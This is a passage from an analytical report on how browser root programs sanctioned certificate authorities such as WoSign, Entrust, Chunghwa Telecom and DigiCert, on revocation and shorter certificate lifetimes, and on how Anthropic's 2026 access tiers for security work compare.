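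The most serious charge was that WoSign had backdated certificates. The industry had banned CAs from signing certificates with SHA-1, an insecure hash function, from January 1, 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. But the CA writes the start date itself, and the signature doesn't prove when it was made, so browsers would accept a SHA-1 certificate signed in March 2016 but dated December 2015.

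Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, describes the evidence that WoSign backdated SHA-1 certificates. Almost all of one type of these certificates were dated during working hours in China, with a dip at lunchtime, which suggested that they needed an employee's approval. The exception was a group of 62 dated Sunday, December 20, 2015, spread over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it far more likely that WoSign had signed these later and backdated them.

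Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, because Chrome required these before it would display a certificate's Extended Validation status. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates. In WoSign's nearly 900 other certificates of this kind, the gap never exceeded 51 hours.

WoSign blamed processing delays and a software bug. It conceded that it should not have issued those six, or two others that a researcher had obtained by experimenting with its software, but insisted that the remaining 54 were genuine. Those eight were the cases where someone outside the company had proof of the date. WoSign later admitted to 64 backdated certificates, including two that another CA had signed.

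### The purchase of StartCom

The other CA was StartCom, an Israeli company. WoSign took full ownership of it on November 1, 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla requires CAs to disclose a change of ownership, but WoSign did not disclose this one and denied it when asked. After the evidence became public, WoSign called the deal "an equity investment" and maintained that the two businesses were separate.

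StartCom's certificates suggested otherwise. In hexadecimal, WoSign's serial numbers always began with a digit from 1 to 6. StartCom closed its website for a few days in December 2015 for an upgrade, and the serial numbers on its new certificates then followed the same pattern. Its quiet days for issuing certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

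The two backdated certificates were for Tyro, an Australian payments company that still needed SHA-1 for older equipment. Worldpay, another payments company with the same problem, openly asked the CA/Browser Forum for an exception in February 2016. The browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue Worldpay's certificates. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, attended the meeting where members discussed the exception, so he knew that a CA needed permission.

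Tyro's old certificate expired on June 7, 2016. The next day, a SHA-1 replacement from StartCom appeared in the public logs with a start date of December 20, 2015, when StartCom's website was closed. Mozilla concluded that WoSign and StartCom shared systems and management and that any sanction should cover both.

WoSign proposed that browsers restrict it to the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, because its users in China deserved a trustworthy CA as much as anyone else.

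### A cut-off date that depended on WoSign's honesty

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after October 21, 2016. WoSign had just been caught falsifying these dates, so Mozilla threatened to drop both companies immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

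Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, announced that Chrome would accept an older certificate only if it met Chrome's logging rules or belonged to a known customer on a limited list of domains. Google would then shorten the list in later releases until it was empty. This was safer than relying on the date alone, but some customers with genuine old certificates lost access to Chrome's users. Ristic (2017) explained that without widespread logging, nobody could verify when a CA had really signed a certificate, and many websites had problems as a result.

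WoSign and StartCom could reapply with new roots. Mozilla's investigators had proposed requiring at least a year's wait, an outside readiness audit, a security review of all their certificate-issuing software, and logging of every certificate. Neither company had been readmitted when Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) announced that the old roots would be fully removed in January 2018.

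### How log timestamps solve the problem

If a browser rejects certificates that a CA issues after October 21, the CA can still sign one on November 20 and give it a start date of October 1. A browser that checks only the start date will accept it.

To prevent backdating, Chrome now accepts a certificate from a distrusted CA only if it contains at least one log timestamp from before the cut-off. If the CA submits a certificate to the logs on November 20, after the cut-off, the logs stamp it November 20, and Chrome rejects it whatever start date the CA wrote. A certificate that the CA actually signed on October 1 contains timestamps from about that day, so it works until it expires, and its owner has until then to find another CA. Once all the old certificates have expired, Google can delete the root without breaking any website.

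The rule works because browsers now require logging and certificates no longer last for years. Adrian points out that in the 2010s browsers often dealt with certificates that were two to five years old, many of them missing from the logs. By March 2025, when he wrote, new certificates could last at most 398 days.

Browsers can also set the cut-off date in the past. If someone breaks into a CA, a date just before the break-in blocks everything the intruder signed and spares the older certificates. If today's logs had existed when DigiNotar was broken into, browsers could have kept the certificates that Dutch public bodies had obtained from it before the break-in.

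The rule depends on the logs' timestamps being accurate. A dishonest log operator could help a CA by backdating a timestamp, but Adrian knows of no such case, and browsers could respond by requiring every timestamp in a certificate to predate the cut-off. An AI developer would not need such logs or checks for its own grants of access, because it records when it gave each one.

Chrome's protection does not cover all the software that relies on a CA. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) examines programs other than browsers that copy Mozilla's list of roots. Most of them had no way to apply a cut-off date. Some ignored the date and would go on accepting a distrusted CA's new certificates. Others dropped the root and would reject the CA's old certificates too, including those on mail servers.

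Ayer also thought Firefox's version of the cut-off did almost nothing for security. In 2024 Firefox still checked the certificate's own date and did not yet require logging, so a CA could backdate a certificate, keep it out of the logs and probably never get caught. Ayer would have limited the expiry date instead. Backdating would not get around that limit, because Firefox would reject a certificate that expires too late, whatever signing date it carries. Firefox on desktop began requiring logging a few months later, which makes secret backdating much harder.

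### Entrust and the missing link

Browsers stopped trusting Entrust, a large and long-established CA, over mistakes that put nobody in danger. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson alerted Entrust that its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required link to its published practices. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* reports about 26,668 such certificates. The names and keys in them were correct, and visitors to the websites would have noticed nothing.

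The rules required Entrust to revoke them within five days. Instead, it kept issuing certificates with the same fault and did not begin revoking the old ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link had no effect on security, and that mass revocation would hurt its customers and the wider web. It also proposed changing the rule to make the link optional. After heavy criticism it gave in, but by May 1 had revoked only 55% of the certificates.

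More cases followed within weeks. Entrust found 1,176 certificates without the setting that marks them as valid for websites, and by May 1 it had revoked about a quarter of them. In another case, 6,008 otherwise correct certificates did not match Entrust's published practices because the document contained a mistake. Entrust (2024) corrected the document and reported its "decision not to revoke" the certificates.

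Entrust had promised that this would not happen again. In 2020 it had used the wrong hash function in some certificates and at first planned to let them expire. Under pressure, it revoked them and made seven commitments, including never again deciding against revocation, planning to meet the deadlines, and encouraging customers to automate certificate replacement, which makes mass revocation much easier. In May 2024 Mozilla gave Entrust a month to explain how the new failures compared with those promises.

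Entrust's answer, on June 7, did not satisfy the readers of Mozilla's mailing list. One went through the seven commitments and found several repeated in the new plan. The plan also marked as "Complete" a new committee to oversee changes, without explaining what the committee would decide or how anyone could tell whether it worked. Others noticed that Entrust charged customers extra for automation, which it had been promising to encourage for four years.

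On June 27, before Mozilla had finished its review, Google announced that after six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments, it could no longer justify trusting Entrust. It first set the cut-off at October 31, then moved it to November 11 to match the release of Chrome 131.

Ben Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's list, announced on July 31 in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Firefox would follow, with a cut-off of November 30. He found Entrust's new commitments "not meaningfully different" from those of 2020.

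Existing certificates continued to work in both browsers. Entrust kept many of its customer relationships and became a registration authority for another CA, SSL.com. Entrust would check applicants' identities, while SSL.com would check that they controlled their domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and be responsible for any failures. *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), a January thread, discusses the sale of Entrust's public certificate business to Sectigo, the CA formerly called Comodo. Adrian reports that the cut-off in Chrome caused no unexpected errors for users.

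Entrust was probably right that the missing link was harmless, and replacing thousands of certificates in five days would have been hard on its customers. But the deadline also tests whether a CA can cancel certificates quickly when there is real danger. Entrust insisted that it could, yet it also complained that a handful of compliance staff had to investigate incidents, warn customers and write all the reports. And if a CA chooses which rules to follow, browser makers can't tell whether it will follow the next one. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) lists two excuses that root programs regularly see through, both of which Entrust had used: that the rules should change while an incident is still open, and that a breach doesn't matter for security.

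### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and the removals of 2026

On May 30, 2025, Google announced the same sanction for Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese CA, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. Chrome 139 and later versions would reject their certificates if the earliest log timestamp was after July 31. Google gave almost the same reasons as for Entrust and added that both companies had shown a "loss of integrity" over the past year. The announcement named no incidents, so readers had to search the public reports to learn what the two CAs had done.

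The companies could not relax their standards while their old certificates expired. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that further failures could lead to faster removal or limits on which domains they could issue certificates for. Businesses that used the certificates on internal systems could override Chrome's decision on their own computers.

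Mozilla handled Chunghwa differently. It was already planning to stop accepting one of the company's old roots for websites. Mozilla's *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* considered a short delay because Taiwan's government was replacing about 12,000 certificates on its websites, each with one new certificate from Chunghwa and another from a second CA. Jing (2025), in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs*, corrected social media reports that Firefox was distrusting the whole company. A new Chunghwa certificate could therefore fail in Chrome and still work in Firefox.

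In 2026 Chrome phased out a root belonging to Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, with a cut-off of September 30. Since June 15, Chrome has required the roots on its list to serve only websites, but Firmaprofesional's root also covered services such as electronic signatures and timestamping. The company had twice confirmed that it intended to comply with Google's policy. In its public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company admits that it never turned its plans for a new system into a schedule that met the deadline. It also left three of Google's messages about the policy unanswered.

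Nobody had accused Firmaprofesional of issuing a bad certificate, but it did not fight the decision. By the end of August it had moved its website certificates to DigiCert, and it planned to ask browser makers to remove the old root. Google uses the same method for routine retirements, such as the three older roots listed in DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), which lost Chrome's trust for new certificates on July 1. Ending trust only for new certificates breaks so little that root programs can now do it for much smaller problems than DigiNotar's.

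### What 1,690 incidents show

The WebPKI Observatory, a public dashboard, collects the CA incidents reported on Bugzilla from 2014 to 2025. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* gives its main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the data | 1,690 |
| Found by root programs | 52% |
| Found by outside automated tools | 14% |
| Found by the CA itself | 9% |
| Removals that involved compliance failures | 14 of 16 |
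| Removals that followed a documented pattern of incidents | 10 of 16 |
| Median time from first incident to removal | 3.2 years |

A CA can see its own systems, records and rules, so 9% is a poor result. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the data leave out mistakes that a CA fixed quietly, in breach of its duty to report them. But in the cases from earlier sections, outsiders also found Symantec's test certificates, Fina's certificates for Cloudflare's address and TURKTRUST's forgotten intermediate.

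Governance failures, such as missed disclosure deadlines and breaches of a CA's own published rules, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Wilson (2026) read 141 reports for *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* and similarly found that most problems came from the way CAs prepare and publish compliance information, or from rules they had not fully built into their automated systems. Few came from weak cryptography or recklessness.

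The figures don't establish the blog's conclusion that distrust is "largely predictable" from the public record. They show that most of the CAs that browsers removed had a history of incidents, but not how many CAs with a similar history are still trusted. If there are dozens, a bad record is a weak predictor of removal. The 3.2-year figure is also hard to interpret because it covers only the CAs that were removed, but it does suggest that root programs give a failing CA a lot of time.

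Root programs are also examining a smaller share of the cases. Mozilla took part in 79% of them in 2017. By 2025 its share was 8% and Chrome's was 18%, while the number of cases had roughly doubled. The two programs' combined share is now about a third of Mozilla's in 2017. Some of the unexamined cases are surely trivial, but that was also true in 2017.

The Observatory acknowledges several limits. Bugzilla misses incidents that never became public, the figures for each CA's certificate issuance count only unexpired certificates, and sorting removals by cause takes judgment. Because there are only 16 removals, reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the result.

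### Chrome's power

Chrome has a 78% market share, according to the Observatory, so a CA that loses Chrome's trust cannot realistically sell certificates for public websites, whatever the other browsers decide. Google writes the policy, judges the CA's conduct and enforces its own decision.

How Google uses this power matters as much as its size. With WoSign, Mozilla published its evidence and a proposed sanction, then invited comments before deciding. When Google decided to distrust Chunghwa and Netlock, it gave only a short, general explanation. The incident reports behind the decision are public, but a CA that wants to dispute it cannot tell which incidents counted most. Naming the decisive incidents in a few paragraphs would take Google little effort and would show other CAs what to avoid.

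Some participants in the Entrust discussion objected to browser makers interfering at all. Jeffrey Walton argued that customers, not Mozilla, should punish a CA for charging too much. Mike Shaver replied that a CA's first responsibility is to the web's users, not to its customers. Shaver had the better argument, because a website owner may be happy with a CA that never forces a certificate replacement, but the website's visitors cannot choose a different CA. Only a browser maker can act for all of them at once.

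### Enforcement that depends on the browser

Microsoft trusts 346 roots, more than any other root program, but the Observatory found no recorded comment from it on any of the 1,690 incidents. Microsoft may be raising problems with CAs in private, and it acted quickly over Fina's certificates, though these mainly endangered its own users. A root program that accepts more CAs than its rivals and takes no visible part in checking them exposes its users to risks that other programs have already refused.

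Penalties for the same offense also vary. In *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, a former CA engineer reports never having seen a root program impose any measure for late revocation, and favors intermediate steps before full distrust. The post cites Let's Encrypt, which once failed to revoke a batch of faulty certificates and remained in the root programs. The incident led to a standard way for a CA to tell a website's software to renew its certificate early, so that the CA can replace many certificates quickly.

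### Protection by size

Adrian accepts that larger CAs, such as Symantec, took longer to remove in the past. Google's test, as written, also favors large CAs because it measures a CA's value by how many websites and users depend on it. The same failure can therefore justify removing a small national CA but not a very large one.

DigiCert is the best comparison for Entrust. In July 2024, a month after Google's decision on Entrust, DigiCert found that it had issued a large group of certificates without properly checking that the applicants controlled the domains. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke them. According to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*, it revoked all 83,267 but took five days. DigiCert had more certificates to revoke than Entrust and a more serious fault to fix, but browsers continued to trust it.

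Conduct, as well as size, may explain the different outcomes. DigiCert discussed the delay with the root programs, set a new deadline of 120 hours and met it, while Entrust first refused to revoke and then needed months. A small CA that behaved as DigiCert did might also have survived. Nobody can be sure, because root programs do not publish how they weigh one case against another.

Timestamp cut-offs have made it easier to remove a large CA, since doing so no longer breaks the websites that already use it. But Chrome has so far used them only against CAs much smaller than Symantec was. If it distrusted one of the largest, other CAs would have to take over millions of renewals within the lifetime of a single certificate.

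## Revocation and short-lived certificates

Distrust applies to a whole CA, but often only one certificate is compromised, such as when someone steals a website's private key. The CA can then revoke that certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires. For years revocation gave users little protection, because an attacker could easily keep a browser from learning that a certificate had been revoked. Browser makers have since changed how they check for revoked certificates, and the industry is shortening certificate lifetimes so that a compromised certificate soon expires even if nobody revokes it.

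### Why asking the CA did not work

CAs first used certificate revocation lists (CRLs), signed files listing the serial numbers of unexpired certificates they had revoked. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, examines a Let's Encrypt list with 1,562 entries. Software could rely on its copy for nine days and might accept a newly revoked certificate during that time. Downloading a whole list to check one certificate was also too slow for browsers.

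OCSP, the protocol that DigiNotar's responder used, let a browser check a single certificate with the CA instead. If no answer came, the browser could refuse the connection (hard-fail) or continue as if the certificate were good (soft-fail), and browser vendors chose soft-fail.

Adam Langley of Google explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why browsers don't insist on an answer when they check whether a certificate has been revoked. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often have an encrypted login page but block all other traffic, including requests to the CA. The OCSP servers that answer these checks also fail at times. If browsers required an answer, an attacker could knock many websites offline by flooding one CA's servers.

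But soft-fail makes the check useless against most attackers with a stolen key. To use the key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps with a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or through control of a country's internet cables. That attacker can usually block the OCSP request too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker could get around DigiNotar's rule of rejecting unrecorded certificates in the same way.

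Attackers who can divert a website's traffic without controlling the victim's connection, for example by changing the site's DNS entry, have another way around the revocation check. A server may attach, or "staple", a recent OCSP response to its certificate, so the attacker can save a "good" response from before the revocation and staple it for the few days it remains valid. Someone who controls a site's traffic can also pass a CA's domain check and get new certificates without the owner's knowledge.

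Langley made an exception for signed software. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program usually can't block that person's OCSP requests, so even a soft-fail check helps.

The checks also slowed browsing and reduced privacy. In 2012, a successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds and let the CA see which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Chrome stopped making these checks by default for most certificates that year.

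### Lists that browsers download

Chrome uses CRLSets instead. Google collects the CAs' revocation lists, selects some entries and sends them to Chrome through its update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack.

Google uses CRLSets mainly for emergencies and includes only some other revocations, according to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*. Mozilla's *CRLite*, which describes a competing system, reports that CRLSets cover about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Google had hoped to include the revocations that mattered for security and leave out routine replacements, but CAs mostly did not label them well enough to tell them apart. About half of all revocations still have no stated reason. If someone steals a small website's key and the owner revokes the certificate, most copies of Chrome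 will probably still accept it.

Firefox's system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate in the Certificate Transparency logs. Mozilla compresses about 300 megabytes of CAs' revocation lists into an average download of 300 kilobytes a day. It can do this because the logs list the certificates that exist. A compact filter flags every revoked certificate along with some good ones. Mozilla tests this filter against the known certificates to find the false alarms, then builds a second filter that removes them.

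Firefox updates its copy of the CRLite revocation data every 12 hours and checks certificates against it without contacting anyone, so the check reveals nothing about the user's browsing. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. The typical time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite took over most of the checks.

CAs are abandoning OCSP, which the industry's rules no longer require. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Aas gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, since a government could legally compel a CA to record who visited which site. Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Changes* (2025) announced that Google's CA would drop OCSP from most of its certificates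 in the second half of 2025. Mozilla planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142.

The retreat from OCSP also ended an attempt at hard-fail checking. A website owner could request a certificate with a marker, Must-Staple, that instructed browsers to reject the certificate unless the server attached a fresh OCSP response. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that very few customers used Must-Staple, and Let's Encrypt has refused requests for it since May 2025.

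### DigiCert's customers and the court order

Better revocation lists cannot help if a CA delays revocation because its customers aren't ready to replace their certificates. This was part of the reason Entrust refused to revoke certificates in 2024. It also caused DigiCert's mass revocation that July to run four days past its 24-hour deadline, which the company had planned to meet.

DigiCert had left an underscore off the start of a random code that some customers put in DNS to prove they controlled a domain. According to its incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company filed its first public report at 02:17 UTC on July 29 but did not notify customers until 22:36, and it counted the 24-hour revocation deadline from then. Many customers missed the notice, and some thought the email was a scam. *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned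 of temporary disruption to websites and services.

One customer, Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract (heise, *DigiCert*). Alegeus told the court that it had to coordinate certificate replacement with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024).

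The court granted a temporary restraining order on July 30, about three and a half hours before the deadline. A court can issue such an order after hearing from only one side. The CA/Browser Forum slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) list the arguments for it: millions of consumers would suffer, a seven-day delay was unimportant, and DigiCert would lose nothing by waiting. According to the slides, the court did not receive all the contract documents. The main services agreement was, by its own terms, the entire agreement and had no relevant clause on revocation, although DigiCert's certificate terms did allow it.

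Within an hour of the order, DigiCert extended the deadline to 120 hours for everyone. It had already been discussing the risk to critical infrastructure with customers and root programs, so the lawsuit was not the only reason. But until then it had rejected every request for a delay and had no system for judging them. After one customer got an exception, others claimed exceptional circumstances faster than DigiCert's staff could review their claims.

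Google could not excuse the delay but told DigiCert that the delay alone would not lead to a penalty. Google agreed that customers faced real difficulties and that critical infrastructure was at stake.

A commenter named Alex on *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* asked what the danger was in leaving Alegeus's certificates alone, since the lawsuit showed that Alegeus had authorized them. I think Alex is right that those certificates posed almost no risk. The danger is the precedent, because if customers can easily get court orders blocking revocation, a CA may be unable to revoke certificates quickly when an attacker has one.

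Ryan Dickson of Google suggested having CAs check each domain by several methods, so that a flaw in one would not require revocation. DigiCert liked the idea but did not commit to a date.

DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Some customers with automated systems also missed the 24-hour deadline, because their software renewed certificates on a schedule and could not receive a signal to renew early. DigiCert's one firm commitment was to support ACME Renewal Information (ARI), the standard for such signals. Even so, automation may not be enough. Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* covers a later case in which Microsoft's CA missed a five-day deadline, although Google had understood that only about 10% of its domains depended on manual work.

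### From 398 days to 47

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved Apple's proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 in three steps. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favor, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also in favor.

According to the ballot, a certificate records what was true when the CA issued it and becomes less reliable with age. Revocation requires several parties to act, while browsers reliably reject expired certificates. The Forum had already shortened lifetimes from the 60 months its first rules allowed.

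The table takes its dates from *Shorter certificates are coming* and its limits on reusing domain checks from Postbox Services' *TLS certificate lifetimes*. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of a reused domain check | Average time a stolen key works | Oldest check behind a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 199 days | 796 days |
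| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 100 days | 400 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 50 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 23.5 days | 57 days |

CAs have moved slightly ahead of the deadlines. DigiCert cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 199 days on February 24, 2026, a change Stanford announced to its staff and students in *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*. DigiCert will go to 99 days on March 1, 2027. Its first 199-day certificates did not expire until September 2026, and some certificates issued for 398 days will last until April 2027. It is therefore too early to judge how well organizations that renew by hand are coping.

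Let's Encrypt, whose certificates have long lasted 90 days, is shortening them more than the rules require. Its default lifetime will fall to 64 days on February 10, 2027, and to 45 days in 2028, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Customers can also choose six-day certificates. In 2014, Langley suggested lifetimes of only days, writing that with them "revocation would take care of itself".

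### How long a stolen key works

If a thief copies a website's key at a random moment in its certificate's lifetime and nobody notices, the certificate will remain valid for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, 23.5 days for a 47-day one and three days for a six-day one.

Sites that renew early do somewhat worse than this. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing after about two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime, or on day 31 for a 47-day certificate. A thief who copies the key while the site is using it has 16 to 47 days left to use it, or about 31 on average. For a six-day certificate, the average is four days.

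The site also has to create a new key at each renewal. Otherwise, the thief can use the stolen key with the new certificate, which the server sends to every visitor, so the shorter lifetime doesn't stop the misuse.

Revocation can work faster than expiry for a Firefox user, whose revocation list updates twice a day, but it depends on the owner discovering the theft, and expiry does not.

DigiNotar's fake Google certificate, created on July 10, 2011, shows how much a certificate's maximum lifetime matters. A 47-day certificate would have expired on August 26, three days before DigiNotar revoked it and after most of the damage was done. A six-day certificate would have expired on July 16, before the large-scale attack began on August 4, though the attackers might then have moved faster.

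### When the evidence expires

A certificate's expiry date limits how long browsers accept it. A separate limit on reusing domain checks determines how old the CA's evidence can be when it signs.

Under the old limits, someone could prove control of a domain, sell it the next day, and still get a new certificate for it 398 days after the check. That certificate would work for another 398 days, so the former owner could impersonate the site for more than two years after selling it.

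Shortening only the certificate's lifetime would not have fixed this. If certificates lasted 47 days but a certificate authority could reuse a domain check for 398 days, the former owner could keep renewing for 398 days, and the last certificate would expire 445 days after the check. Limiting reuse to ten days cuts those 445 days to 57. Let's Encrypt will reduce its reuse period from 30 days to 10 in February 2027 and to seven hours in 2028.

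Where a certificate also names a company, the CA may reuse its evidence about the company for longer, though that limit falls from 825 days to 398. An AI developer could similarly rely on outdated evidence if it required users at an approved organization to log in again every day but had checked the organization itself only once, years earlier.

### Keys that outlive a change of owner or provider

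A former owner can also keep using a certificate obtained before the sale. The best evidence on how often keys end up in the wrong hands comes from Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*. They studied five billion certificates from the public logs and looked for three events that leave an outsider with a working key:

- A thief obtains the key. The researchers counted certificates that CAs had revoked for this reason, using lists they downloaded daily for six months.
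- The domain gets a new owner. They compared certificate dates with registration records for .com and .net names from 2016 to 2021.
- The website leaves a hosting provider that managed its certificates and kept the keys. They tracked daily DNS records for three months in 2022 to see which sites left Cloudflare.

On an average day, theft affected about 350 domains, changes of owner about 1,200, and departures from Cloudflare about 7,700. Together these come to less than the abstract's total of more than 15,000 domains a day. The three figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could track only one provider and missed many domain sales.

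The researchers did not measure how often anyone misused a key, and most former owners and providers probably never do. But in a sample of 100,000 domains with certificates left over from a previous owner, about 1% were linked to malware or malicious web pages. The researchers also describe a cheap attack in which someone registers a domain, gets a 13-month certificate, and returns the domain for a refund. The next owner has no reason to suspect anything, and Certificate Transparency does not flag the certificate because the CA issued it properly.

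The researchers then recalculated how long outsiders would have held working keys if every certificate had a shorter maximum lifetime:

| Event | Reduction with a 215-day limit | With a 90-day limit | With a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | 44.3% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| New domain owner | 35.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Departure from Cloudflare | 45.3% | 75.3% | 97.7% |

These are reductions in total days of exposure, not in the number of cases. A 90-day limit would have prevented up to half of the Cloudflare cases but only about 1% of the thefts, because nearly all the thefts occurred within 90 days of the certificate's issue. The theft figures depend heavily on one break-in at GoDaddy, which accounted for over 65% of the revocations.

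The estimates are somewhat optimistic because they assume that nobody would have renewed the certificates that expired sooner. Automated systems would have renewed many of them, sometimes just before the domain changed hands. The researchers call automation a "double-edged sword" because short lifetimes are impractical without it, but it also causes these renewals. Ma and colleagues presented the work to the CA/Browser Forum in October 2024, and the ballot cites it.

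Certificates are rarely revoked after their domain's registration ends. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined certificates that outlived the registration. Where someone had since registered the name again, only 11.6% had been revoked, compared with 3.9% where no one had. The new owner may not know that the old certificate exists. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research that found customers of hosting providers could not revoke certificates the provider had obtained for them.

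### What short lifetimes cannot do

Short certificate lifetimes do not stop a dishonest or careless CA, because it can sign another certificate. The intermediate that CNNIC gave to MCS Holdings was valid for only 15 days, and a firewall using it was forging Google certificates within a day. Fina signed twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address over 18 months, and it could have done the same with six-day certificates. Only public logs and the threat of distrust address this problem.

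A short certificate lifetime doesn't stop a thief who can renew. An intruder who still has access to a web server can copy each new key as the server creates it, or pass the CA's check and get a certificate with a different key. Someone who steals the login for the owner's account with the CA may not need to pass a new check until the last one expires. Let's Encrypt's move to make checks expire after seven hours will leave such a thief little time to do this.

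Short certificate lifetimes help once an intruder loses access. A stolen key then works only until its certificate expires, and the intruder has to break in again to get the next key.

### Outages and dependence on automation

A site that renews a 398-day certificate once a year will have to renew a 47-day certificate about twelve times a year, and a six-day certificate about 90 times, if it follows Let's Encrypt's rule of renewing after two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime. A company with a thousand certificates cannot handle that many renewals by hand.

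Automated renewal can fail too. A script that renews on day 80 works for a 90-day certificate but is too late for a 64-day one, and renewing on day 60 leaves only four days to fix a problem. Even after renewal, the web server may keep using the old certificate until someone restarts the server or reloads its configuration.

British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi failed on November 30, 2026, and a widely discussed post blamed an expired certificate. One theory is that the certificate had been renewed but the old one was still in use on the planes. *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026), published by 12happy, which sells website monitoring, reports that someone checking from the ground found a replacement issued on October 25. Nobody has confirmed the cause.

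The cost of such failures is hard to estimate. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by DigiCert, which sells certificate management software and benefits when firms worry about these failures.

Shorter lifetimes also make websites depend more on their CA. If the CA goes offline just as a site tries to renew a six-day certificate after four days, the site has two days before the certificate expires. A site renewing a 47-day certificate at the same point in its lifetime would have about 16. Browsers avoided hard-fail partly because they did not want websites to stop working whenever a CA's servers did. Six-day certificates bring back some of that risk, but a CA outage would have to last days rather than minutes to take a site down.

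Some organizations will never be able to replace certificates this quickly, because of old equipment or contracts like Alegeus's. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* advises them to run a private CA for those systems and set their own rules. That works for machines and software an organization controls, but not for a public website, because visitors' browsers would not trust the private CA.

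## The access programs of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI opened their programs for elevated access in early 2026 and have changed the rules several times since. The current rules already include protections that took years to become standard on the web, such as credentials that expire within days. But both companies still rely on an approved organization's own statements about some important points, above all whether a system's owner has agreed to an attack on it.

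### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two access programs. Project Glasswing gave a small group of organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) gave other vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the CVP that covers all three model families and has three tiers.

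| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized break-ins, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
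| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team attacks its own organization's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Specialized Access is for red teams that test systems such as flight software, power grids and interbank transfers. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Applicants for Specialized Access must describe the work they can't do in the Red Team tier.

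Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. No root program gives a government a regular role in admitting CAs, although the Dutch state persuaded Mozilla to keep trusting some of DigiNotar's certificates for a week. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without a new review for current models. Symantec likewise inherited trusted partners from VeriSign and never properly tested their work. Anthropic is in a better position because it chose Glasswing's members itself and set strict security requirements for them, but a member whose circumstances had changed would not have had to report this in a new application.

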